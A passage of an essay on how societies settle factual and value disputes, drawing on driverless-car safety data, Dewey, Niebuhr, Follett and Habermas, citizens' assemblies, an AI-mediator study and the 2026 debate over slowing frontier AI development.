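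Nobody said which methods were affected. Soghoian (2026) points out in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that NIST's statement of confidence seems to cover only the published lattice work, and understands that the people who know more are sworn to secrecy. Outsiders had to interpret hints. The head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed, advised people to assume that RSA and another common method were affected. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, said people were reading too much into the announcement.

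The public was now like a judge who has heard two advocates but seen none of the evidence. Officials may have had a good reason to withhold the evidence, because publishing a weakness in encryption that people still use would help attackers before anyone could replace it. But a panel like the one that assessed the lattice papers could examine the findings in private and then say how serious they are, and for which systems, without explaining how the attack works. Soghoian wants the government to brief independent cryptographers and let them talk. The government may be moving in the opposite direction. Soghoian cites a Reuters report that the NSA has proposed that researchers who continue this work at AI companies should hold security clearances and give it a first look at what they find.

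### Are driverless cars safer?

Driverless cars show how a government might combine these procedures. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Fortune reported in November 2026, in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, that the company had analysed more than 270 million driverless miles and found that its cars had been in 82% fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers would have been. On 11 November, California barred the cars from freeways after several drove into a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said that nobody had been hurt and the cars had hit nothing, and it paused its driverless freeway rides across the country.

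In a party debate, Waymo's supporters would repeat the 82% figure and its opponents would describe the car that tried to pass the police. Both would be telling the truth. The figure covers injury crashes over all the miles in the analysis, while the ban was a response to freeway behaviour that had not injured anyone but might.

Opposed advocates are most useful here for finding failures. Waymo knows more about its cars than anyone else, but gains little by publicizing their mistakes. Taxi drivers, rival companies, residents and fire departments have reasons to look for those mistakes. In 2023 San Francisco's fire chief told regulators that driverless cars had got in firefighters' way more than 50 times that year. These incidents would not appear in a count of injury crashes.

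However, advocates can expose only what they can see. In October 2023 a car belonging to Cruise, then Waymo's main rival, ran over a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise did not tell regulators about the dragging at first. California suspended Cruise's permits after officials saw the full video, and the company later admitted to filing a false report. So the state needs to require companies to hand over recordings and incident logs, with heavy penalties for omissions.

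An independent panel would be better at working out what the 82% reduction means. If human drivers on the same streets would have had 4 injury crashes per million miles, they would have had 1,080 over 270 million miles, and Waymo's cars would have had about 194. Chance could easily change Waymo's count to 167 or 222, but the reduction would still be between 79% and 85%. Chance is therefore not a serious explanation for the reduction, and the dispute is about the human crash rate used for comparison.

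The human figure is an estimate, and it is easy to get wrong. American road safety officials think that the police never hear about nearly a third of injury crashes. A company that reports every bump may look worse than human drivers who don't, so an analyst might reasonably raise the human figure. If the 4 includes this adjustment, removing it lowers the human rate to about 2.7 and Waymo's advantage to about 74%. A critic could also ask whether the human drivers had older cars or drove more at night. A panel with access to the raw data could try each of these changes and publish the range of results. The advantage would disappear only if the human figure were more than five times too high. Few people who did this calculation would expect so large an error, but it is better for someone Waymo doesn't employ to do it.

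Deaths are harder to assess. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, a research organisation, calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they kill fewer people per mile than human drivers. Waymo has now driven nearly that far. But one death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, and the two sides would first have to agree on which deaths count. In January 2025 a speeding car hit several stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and a person died. That death would count if the rule covered every crash involving a Waymo, but not if it covered only crashes caused by Waymo's software. The two sides ought to choose the rule before they see the next year's figures, because afterwards each will know which rule supports its case.

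The freeway question is the best candidate for an agreed test, because Waymo and its critics expect different results. They could set up 100 construction closures on a private track, with cones, flashing lights and parked police cars, and let the critics arrange them. Suppose the critics think the cars will drive into at least 5% of such closures, and Waymo thinks the rate is now 0.5% or less. If the two sides agree beforehand that the cars pass with no more than one failure, cars with a 5% failure rate would pass the test only about 4% of the time, while cars with a 0.5% failure rate would pass about 91% of the time.

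Waymo has lost access to freeways in California, so it has a strong reason to agree to such a test. Its opponents now have less reason to agree, as Mazur would have predicted, and the state might have to announce that it will hold the test with or without them. If the cars passed, officials would still have to decide whether to accept one failure in every hundred or two hundred closures on a real freeway, where someone may be working behind the cones.

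## Conflicts of interest and value

Suppose tests show that driverless cars get safely through 199 of every 200 road closures. Passengers who want a cheap ride home may think that is good enough, while the road workers at those closures may not. Both groups have the figure right, but they disagree because they want different things, which more trials would not change.

Dewey described critics who said that the experimental method works on nature but fails on society because society, unlike nature, is full of class interests. He replied in 1935, "Of course, there are conflicting interests; otherwise there would be no social problems." For him, the question was how to settle them to the benefit of everyone, or at least the great majority.

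### Bringing the conflict into the open

Dewey wants people to state their competing claims in public, where others can judge them by wider interests than either side represents. For example, the interests of munitions makers clash with those of most other people. The more publicly and scientifically people weigh the two sides' claims, he says, the more likely they are to discover the public interest and act on it. He sees a similar conflict between the financiers who control industry and, in his view, profit from keeping goods scarce, and the idle workers and hungry consumers who suffer from the scarcity. He blames violent strife on the failure to bring such conflicts into the open.

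He also distrusted claims that some classes have no interests in common. A man who makes shells for a living has an interest in arms sales, for example, but he may also have a son old enough to fight.

The munitions example was topical because a US Senate committee led by Gerald Nye had begun to investigate the arms trade in 1934. It held 93 hearings and questioned more than 200 witnesses, including the banker J. P. Morgan Jr. It exposed large wartime profits and bribes to foreign officials, but found little hard evidence that arms makers had conspired to take the country into the First World War. In August 1935 Congress passed the first of several laws restricting arms sales to countries at war. For two months in 1939, these restrictions stopped Britain and France from buying American weapons to use against Germany. The hearings brought an interest into the open, as Dewey wanted, but Congress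 could not work out which countries should have arms just from knowing that companies profited from selling them.

Conflicts of interest are harder still to resolve when most people really would gain at somebody's expense. Suppose a dam would give clean water to a city of a million people and flood a village of 300. Engineers can work out how much water the dam would hold and what it would cost to rehouse the villagers. If the interest of the great majority decides the matter, the city will build the dam, but the villagers could fairly object to deciding it that way.

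### Testing a value by acting on it

Dewey believed people could also inquire into their values. He distinguished between liking something and judging that it is good. People who say they like something report a fact about themselves. People who judge that it is good also predict that they will still approve of it after acting on the judgement and seeing the results, and that prediction can be false.

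The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a value, as Dewey understood it, to a technology that people built to solve one problem and that may get in the way when circumstances change. Dewey thought this had happened to the old liberal ideal of freedom from government interference. The ideal had once protected people from arbitrary rulers, but by the 1930s he thought it hindered reforms that would make most people freer.

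Stockholm ran something close to such a test in 2006, when it charged drivers to enter or leave the inner city during a seven-month trial. Only about a third of residents supported the charge beforehand. Traffic across the boundary fell by about a fifth, and that September a small majority of the city's voters chose to keep the charge. Support later rose to around 70%. Some people had evidently been wrong about how much they would mind paying, or how much they would enjoy quieter streets.

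But most of the surrounding towns that held their own votes rejected the charge. Their residents could read the same traffic figures, but they were more likely to drive in and pay it. A trial can correct people who misjudged how they would feel about a policy, but it can't reconcile two groups when each gets what it expected and one still dislikes the policy.

Judging a value by its consequences also leads to a regress, because deciding which consequences are good requires another value. Dewey thought people could rely for the moment on values that nobody was questioning and question them later if they caused trouble, much as a chemist trusts a thermometer during one experiment and checks it in another. Dewey did not promise that this would always produce agreement. In an essay on ethics, he treated what people want, what others may demand of them, and what people admire as separate sources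 of moral claims. When these conflict, a person has to make "the best adjustment he can among forces which are genuinely disparate".

### Power, lasting division and reasonable refusal

The American theologian Reinhold Niebuhr attacked Dewey by name in *Moral Man and Immoral Society* (1932). He wrote that physical scientists had overcome traditions based on ignorance, but social reformers face traditions that protect powerful people's economic interests. Better social science would not persuade those people, he argued, because everyone's interests shape their reasoning to some degree. Niebuhr thought groups were worse than individuals in this respect. A landlord may let one struggling tenant off the rent, but landlords as a class seldom lower rents voluntarily. He concluded that "power must be challenged by power", and suggested that Black Americans boycott shops that took their money but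 would not employ them.

Black residents of Montgomery, Alabama, began boycotting the city's segregated buses in 1955. The bus company already knew that they objected to segregation. By staying off the buses for more than a year, they made their objection expensive to ignore. Segregation on the buses ended only after federal courts ruled it unconstitutional, so legal argument also contributed.

Niebuhr was right that the people who benefit from an injustice often already know about it. But a side's power doesn't show that it is right. Segregationists in the South also used economic pressure, by having people fired for supporting integration. Anyone who says which side used its power justly has to give reasons, and the other side will dispute them.

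The Belgian political theorist Chantal Mouffe, in *Agonistic Representative Democracy in Europe*, holds that some conflicts are permanent and necessarily leave society divided, whereas Marx expected a revolution to end the conflict between classes. She contrasts her view with the usual liberal picture of politics as joint action and consensus. She takes the distinction between friend and enemy from Carl Schmitt, but wants democracy to change how opponents treat each other. In Electra's *Agonistic Democracy and Populism*, opponents become adversaries, who fight each other's ideas hard but never question each other's right to defend them. People who reject the basic rules of democracy remain enemies and cannot take part.

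Mouffe's view gives party debate a purpose that does not depend on finding the truth: letting people fight without violence. It also requires more agreement than it first seems to, because citizens have to agree on the rules and on who has broken them badly enough to be excluded. Her claim of permanence is also hard to prove. Catholics and Protestants in Germany once fought wars over their differences, but few Germans now vote based on them. Mouffe could answer that other divisions have taken their place, but no one can show in advance that a particular quarrel will last.

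The philosopher Robert Talisse objects to Dewey's ideal itself, arguing in *Saving Pragmatist Democratic Theory (from Itself)* (2010) that it cannot accommodate "reasonable pluralism", John Rawls's name for the fact that free people who reason well still reach different views of how to live. Dewey saw democracy as a way of life that improves the people who take part in it. He called this improvement "growth", according to a review of Joshua Forstenzer's *Deweyan Experimentalism and the Problem of Method in Political Philosophy* by a frequent collaborator of Talisse's. A monk who believes that the best life is one of obedience, for example, may vote, pay his taxes and respect his neighbours' rights without wanting to grow in Dewey's sense. If the state runs its schools to promote growth, it spends his taxes on an ideal he reasonably rejects.

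Forstenzer, in *Deweyan Democracy, Robert Talisse, and the Fact of Reasonable Pluralism*, replies that Dewey's idea of the good is not "perfectionist" by Rawls's definition, and so leaves room for people who disagree. Whoever is right about Rawls, the objection counts more against Dewey's hopes for schools and culture than against his proposal to treat policies as hypotheses, because the monk can accept a trial of a relief programme without adopting anyone's view of how to live.

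Talisse prefers to base democracy on Peirce's account of inquiry. He argues that anyone who believes something takes it to be true, and so has reason to want the free discussion that would expose a mistake. This argument requires less of citizens than Dewey's ideal, but some will reject it too. The friend who begged Peirce not to read a certain newspaper, for example, wanted him to keep a true belief and thought he should do so by avoiding the other side's arguments.

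### Struggle in Dewey's own work

Dewey had thought about conflict between groups long before Niebuhr attacked him. In *Lectures in Social and Political Philosophy*, his notes for a course he gave in Peking in 1919, he denies that the main conflict is between society and the individual. People form groups around particular interests, such as religion, industry or family life. When one interest dominates the rest, as the church did in medieval Europe, the people who benefit appear to speak for society as a whole, and anyone who challenges them appears selfish or lawless.

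Dewey describes three stages in such a struggle. At first the weaker group accepts its position as part of the natural order. Then circumstances change, and its members become aware of abilities they have no chance to use. Women in industrial countries, he says, had lost some of their household work to factories and gained better education, which left them restless. They demanded freedom as individuals, and their opponents accused them of attacking the family. In the last stage the group has organised and can claim that society needs what its members offer.

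He compares the reformer to a scientist with a hypothesis. The reformer proposes that a change would benefit the community, even if one class loses by it for a time, and people examine the proposal against past and new facts. This is more orderly than trading insults, but it puts the burden of proof on the people who are already worse off. For example, a man who wanted to keep women out of the universities did not have to prove that excluding them did any good.

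The typed notes disappeared for decades, and scholars had only an English translation of a Chinese record of the lectures until a new edition appeared in 2015. Mattarollo (2023), in *La teoría del conflicto social de John Dewey*, argues that Dewey later dropped this theory and should have kept it, since it explains how some interests come to dominate others. Mattarollo also disagrees with Roberto Frega about the women's movement. Frega thinks that, on Dewey's account, the movement helped existing groups work together better, while Mattarollo thinks it challenged a possessive male interest that shaped every other institution. *Agonistic Recognition, Intersections and the Ambivalence of Family Bonds* likewise finds in the lectures a struggle between groups for public recognition. This reading brings Dewey closer to Mouffe, although he expected such struggles to end in a better arrangement.

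The lectures also contain a partial answer to Niebuhr. Dewey says that people cannot avoid physical force in politics and should ask whether they are using it intelligently. Force is wise when it makes people pay attention and reconsider, and unwise when it produces only fear or resentment. By this standard the Montgomery boycott was a good use of force. In 1935 Dewey went further and said that a majority that had chosen a great social change could use force against a minority that resisted it violently.

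In *The Epistemology of Democracy* (2006), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson gives dissent a regular place in Dewey's method. If a policy is a hypothesis, someone has to report that it is failing, and the people it hurts usually know first. She draws on research into village groups that managed forests in India and Nepal. Men ran most of these groups, some of which banned gathering firewood. The women still had to cook, so they broke the rules. They also knew a good deal about the forest that the men did not. Because women had little say, the groups lost both the information they needed to write a workable rule and the complaints that would have shown them it needed changing.

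Anderson prefers majority votes to consensus because a group that must agree will press its dissenters to keep quiet, whereas a vote of 60 to 40 records that many people expect trouble. Officials can then learn from elections, petitions and protests whether the trouble has come. This works only if officials have something to lose by ignoring the complaints. Women who had no say in a forest group could be right about the firewood for years without changing the group's rule, and Niebuhr would have told them to find some way to put pressure on the men.

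### Follett's window and Habermas's test

In *Constructive Conflict* (1925), Mary Parker Follett, an American writer on management and politics, describes a disagreement in a small room of the Harvard library. Another reader wanted the window open, and she wanted it shut. They opened the window in the next room, where nobody was sitting. This satisfied them both, because the other reader wanted more air and Follett wanted only to keep the north wind from blowing on her.

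Follett used the story to distinguish three ways of dealing with conflict. In domination, one side wins. In compromise, each side gives up part of what it wants, as the two readers would have done by leaving the window half open. In integration, the two sides find a new arrangement that gives both what they want. To do so, they have to examine the reasons for their demands, much as people looking for a crux examine the reasons for their conclusions.

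Road workers and passengers in driverless cars might both get what they want. The passengers don't care about driving through a closure, and the workers don't mind driverless cars on other streets. If crews sent the location of every closure to the car companies, the cars could avoid most of them. But somebody has to think of this option, and two parties campaigning for and against driverless cars may have little reason to look for it.

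Follett admitted that integration is impossible in some conflicts, such as when two men want to marry the same woman or two sons both want the old family home. A side that expects to win may also see no need for integration. An employer who can easily replace all the strikers, for example, doesn't have to ask why they want shorter hours.

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas argues that when people need a common rule, it is valid only if everyone it affects could accept it in a discussion that excludes nobody and relies on reasons instead of threats. The villagers below the dam would reject a rule that lets a majority take whatever it needs. They might accept one that lets a city flood land only if the city has no other source of water and gives each household a better home. The city's residents could accept that rule too, since they might one day live in a valley that another city wants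 to flood.

This protects a minority better than Dewey's appeal to the great majority does. But nobody can hold the full discussion, so someone has to guess how it would end, and people tend to guess in their own favour. A villager whose family has farmed the valley for three centuries might refuse any rule that allowed the dam. Habermas accepts that some interests have nothing in common, and says people should then bargain on terms that give each side an equal chance to press its case. Mouffe thinks the search for rules that everyone could accept hides the fact that somebody always loses.

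### How much evidence is enough

Values also affect the part of a dispute that looks purely factual. Nobody is ever certain that a chemical is safe, so someone has to decide when the evidence is strong enough to act on. The philosopher Richard Rudner pointed out in 1953 that the strength of evidence needed depends on how bad a mistake would be. A manufacturer should want much stronger evidence that a medicine contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the risk of such a mistake inductive risk.

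Let *p* be the probability that a chemical is harmful. If a government bans a harmless chemical it loses *B*, and if it permits a harmful one it loses *H*. A ban has the lower expected cost when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*B*, which means when

*p* > *B*/(*B* + *H*).

Suppose banning a harmless chemical would cost $10 million, and allowing a harmful one would cause illnesses costing $90 million. An official who accepts these figures should ban the chemical if the probability of harm is above 10%. An official who gives the illnesses half as much weight would set the threshold at about 18%. If both estimate the probability at 15%, they will disagree about the ban even though they agree on the facts.

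Richard Jeffrey, another philosopher, replied to Rudner that scientists can report the 15% and leave the choice to others. This is good advice, but scientists often have to make choices before they have a probability to report. Heather Douglas (2000) gives the example of pathologists who examined slides of rat livers to find out whether dioxin, an industrial pollutant, causes cancer. Three sets of experts read the same slides over twelve years and counted different numbers of tumours. Some slides were borderline. A pathologist who calls these cancerous will give fewer false reassurances but raise more false alarms, and the probability that reaches the government will already reflect that choice.

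The judges in a science court would have faced the same problem whenever they called a statement established. They could have made the choice visible by reporting two counts, one with the borderline slides and one without. If both counts lead to the same policy, the disagreement about borderline cases doesn't matter.

### Assemblies, deliberative polls and an AI mediator

Some governments now let ordinary citizens make part of the decision. In a citizens' assembly, organisers choose members by lot so that the group resembles the population. The members hear experts and campaigners, discuss the evidence in small groups, and vote on recommendations.

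Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens and a judge spent five weekends on abortion, which the constitution banned in almost all cases. In April 2017, 64% of the members who voted on the question recommended allowing it without restriction as to reasons, most of them with a time limit. In a referendum the following year, 66.4% of voters voted to remove the ban. The assembly showed politicians that a fair sample of citizens could discuss the subject calmly and would accept a change that many politicians had been afraid to propose. It did not show who was right about the moral status of a foetus, and more than a third of its members still disagreed. It probably changed few minds outside the assembly, since about three-quarters of voters said in an exit poll that they had always known how they would vote.

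Later assemblies have had less success. One on gender equality recommended new wording for the constitution's articles on the family and on women's duties at home. The government substituted weaker wording of its own on care, and in March 2024 voters rejected the two amendments, with 68% and 74% voting against. People who did not attend an assembly have no particular reason to follow its recommendations, especially when the government has rewritten them.

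In a deliberative poll, a method developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, researchers survey a random sample before and after its members discuss a subject, without asking them for a joint recommendation. In 2019 Fishkin and colleagues brought more than 500 American voters to Texas for a long weekend. Republican support for making undocumented immigrants return home before they could apply to enter legally fell from 79% to 40%. Democratic support for a federal minimum wage of $15 an hour fell from 83% to 59%. A comparison group that stayed at home changed much less.

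These are large changes on subjects where people usually take their party's side. The participants were learning facts about wages and immigration and coming to care about different things at the same time, so the poll can't show which caused the changes. They also had balanced briefing papers and a moderator, and nobody in the room had a job that depended on winning, so the results are weak evidence of how an election debate affects the people watching it.

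In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to use an AI mediator to bring people to agreement. More than 5,000 people in Britain took part in small groups, which considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each member wrote an opinion privately. The mediator drafted many possible group statements, predicted how each member would rank them, and chose one by combining the predicted rankings as if they were votes. The members criticised this statement, and the mediator revised it.

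Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and agreement within the groups rose by about 8 percentage points. The AI's revised statements gave extra weight to the minority's criticisms, so they did not simply restate the majority view. But the human mediators were ordinary participants, and professionals might have done better. Participants never spoke to each other, and the system did not check their facts. People can also endorse the same statement while expecting different things to follow from it.

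Many people may not want an AI mediator. Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch (2025) surveyed 1,850 people in Germany and found that they were less willing to join a discussion run by AI than one run by people, and expected the AI-run discussion to be of lower quality. An agreement is less useful for settling a dispute if the losing side thinks an AI talked them into it.

### The dispute over the pace of AI

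In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the rate at which they make AI more capable, so that work on preventing harm can keep up. Berkowitz reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026) that within nine hours the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace. On 29 September they signed a voluntary accord to police themselves.

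On 30 November, Amodei outlined a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). According to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), the law would require risk assessments, independent audits and evaluators inside the companies. Companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and the government could block training or releases. Amodei opposes stopping altogether because he thinks a general pause is infeasible, would let authoritarian states build AI first, and would delay great benefits.

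Critics attacked him from opposite directions. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a large company wants rules its smaller rivals can't afford to follow. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, published on 18 November, says that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI "yet races to build it first", has weakened its safety pledges, and "is not a safe AI company".

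Several claims in this dispute are empirical. For example, researchers could test whether 90 days is long enough to make a difference by hiding 100 dangerous faults in a set of models and counting how many an independent team finds. If the team finds 60 in the first month and 62 by the end of the third, the longer wait achieves little, but if the total rises to 95, the extra two months matter a great deal. Planted faults may be easier to find than real ones, so the test would probably overstate how well evaluators find real faults.

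Sacks's point about cost is also partly arithmetic. If an audit costs $5 million, a company with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.05% of its revenue on it, and a company with $20 million spends 25%. A law that covered only the most expensive models would spare the small company. But VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about small models, which people can download and alter, so an exemption that meets Sacks's objection would leave part of the danger in place.

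It is much harder to find out whether Anthropic makes its rivals safer or just faster, because nobody can rerun the past six years without the company. Amodei says that competitors copy its safety practices, partly because job candidates cite those practices to them as the reason they chose Anthropic. He admits that a leading company also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, suspects that some candidates praise a practice to please Anthropic. He also thinks that Anthropic's standard is far too low, and that the company could set an example from second place.

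Everyone in the dispute has interests too. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei asked for a slowdown. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the company raised more than $81 billion by selling shares to the public on 19 November, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. A reputation for safety may well have helped the sale. Several people who signed the statement against Anthropic run AI companies themselves. The organisers could also have been clearer about their role in the statement. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) says that the center "joined" the coalition, but six days later the center wrote in its newsletter that it had led the statement.

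A person's interest in a claim is a reason to check it, but doesn't make it false. One way to check is to compare what the person proposes with what a self-interested person would have asked for. A company that wanted a law mainly for its own protection would probably seek immunity from lawsuits and a ban on stricter state rules. In the passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei argues that companies should stay liable for harm they carelessly cause, and that states should be free to go further in most areas. This counts against the charge of regulatory capture, although the fixed costs would still favour large companies, whatever Amodei intends. Anthropic has also delayed training its next model by six weeks, which is a sacrifice, but a much smaller one than its critics want.

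Follett's method could help with one of these conflicts. Each company says it would accept a slower pace but fears its rivals would not. A rule that binds them all would let each slow down without falling behind the others, which is why Amodei wants a law. Such a rule would not help a start-up that hopes to overtake them or a patient waiting for a treatment.

Amodei raises the patient's case himself. His father died of a disease that doctors could cure a few years later. If AI would lead to treatments that save a million lives a year, a slowdown that delays them by three months would result in 250,000 more deaths. A catastrophe that killed everyone would end about 8 billion lives, so if all these lives count equally, the delay is worthwhile when it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than about 1 in 32,000.

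Suppose three months of extra work would remove one-hundredth of the danger. The typical sceptic in the 2023 forecasting project put the risk at 0.12%, so the delay would lower it by about 1 in 83,000, which is too little to justify waiting. The typical concerned participant put the risk at 20%, so the delay would lower it by 1 in 500, which is more than enough. These two people value lives in the same way but disagree about slowing down. Much of the apparent conflict between caution and compassion may therefore be a disagreement about probabilities.

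People may also disagree because their values differ. Someone might give more weight to people who are ill now than to those a catastrophe might kill, or might count the people who would never be born because of it. Others will refuse to risk everyone's lives, whatever the odds, or will think that an authoritarian government with the most powerful AI would be nearly as bad as extinction. The phrase "not a safe AI company" raises both a factual question, how dangerous Anthropic's models are, and a question of value, how much danger people should accept.

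The signatures on the statement show how easily people can agree on such a phrase. Two of the signers are Nate Soares, who leads an institute that wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement that wants AI to develop faster. Both can reject Anthropic's position, which lies between theirs. Their agreement is sincere, but it gives Congress very little help in deciding what law to pass, because the two would give opposite advice on what to do next.

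Karpf asks whether the AI industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all. The companies know things that the public doesn't. VandeHei and Allen report that many OpenAI and Anthropic employees believe their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be released safely. Evaluators inside the companies could check this and report what they find, as long as the companies neither choose them nor edit their reports. A citizens' assembly could then consider how much risk people are willing to take for faster cures. Ireland's assembly took five months to consider abortion, so an assembly on AI would have to start well before the decision was urgent.

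Public argument has so far had little effect on the law. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described the warnings in September as running into political intransigence in Washington, and eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay there was no new law. Niebuhr would have expected this, since most of the people who want a law have given Congress little reason to fear refusing. Even a Congress that weighed every American's interests fairly would leave out most of the people affected, because an AI catastrophe or a cure would also affect people in other countries.
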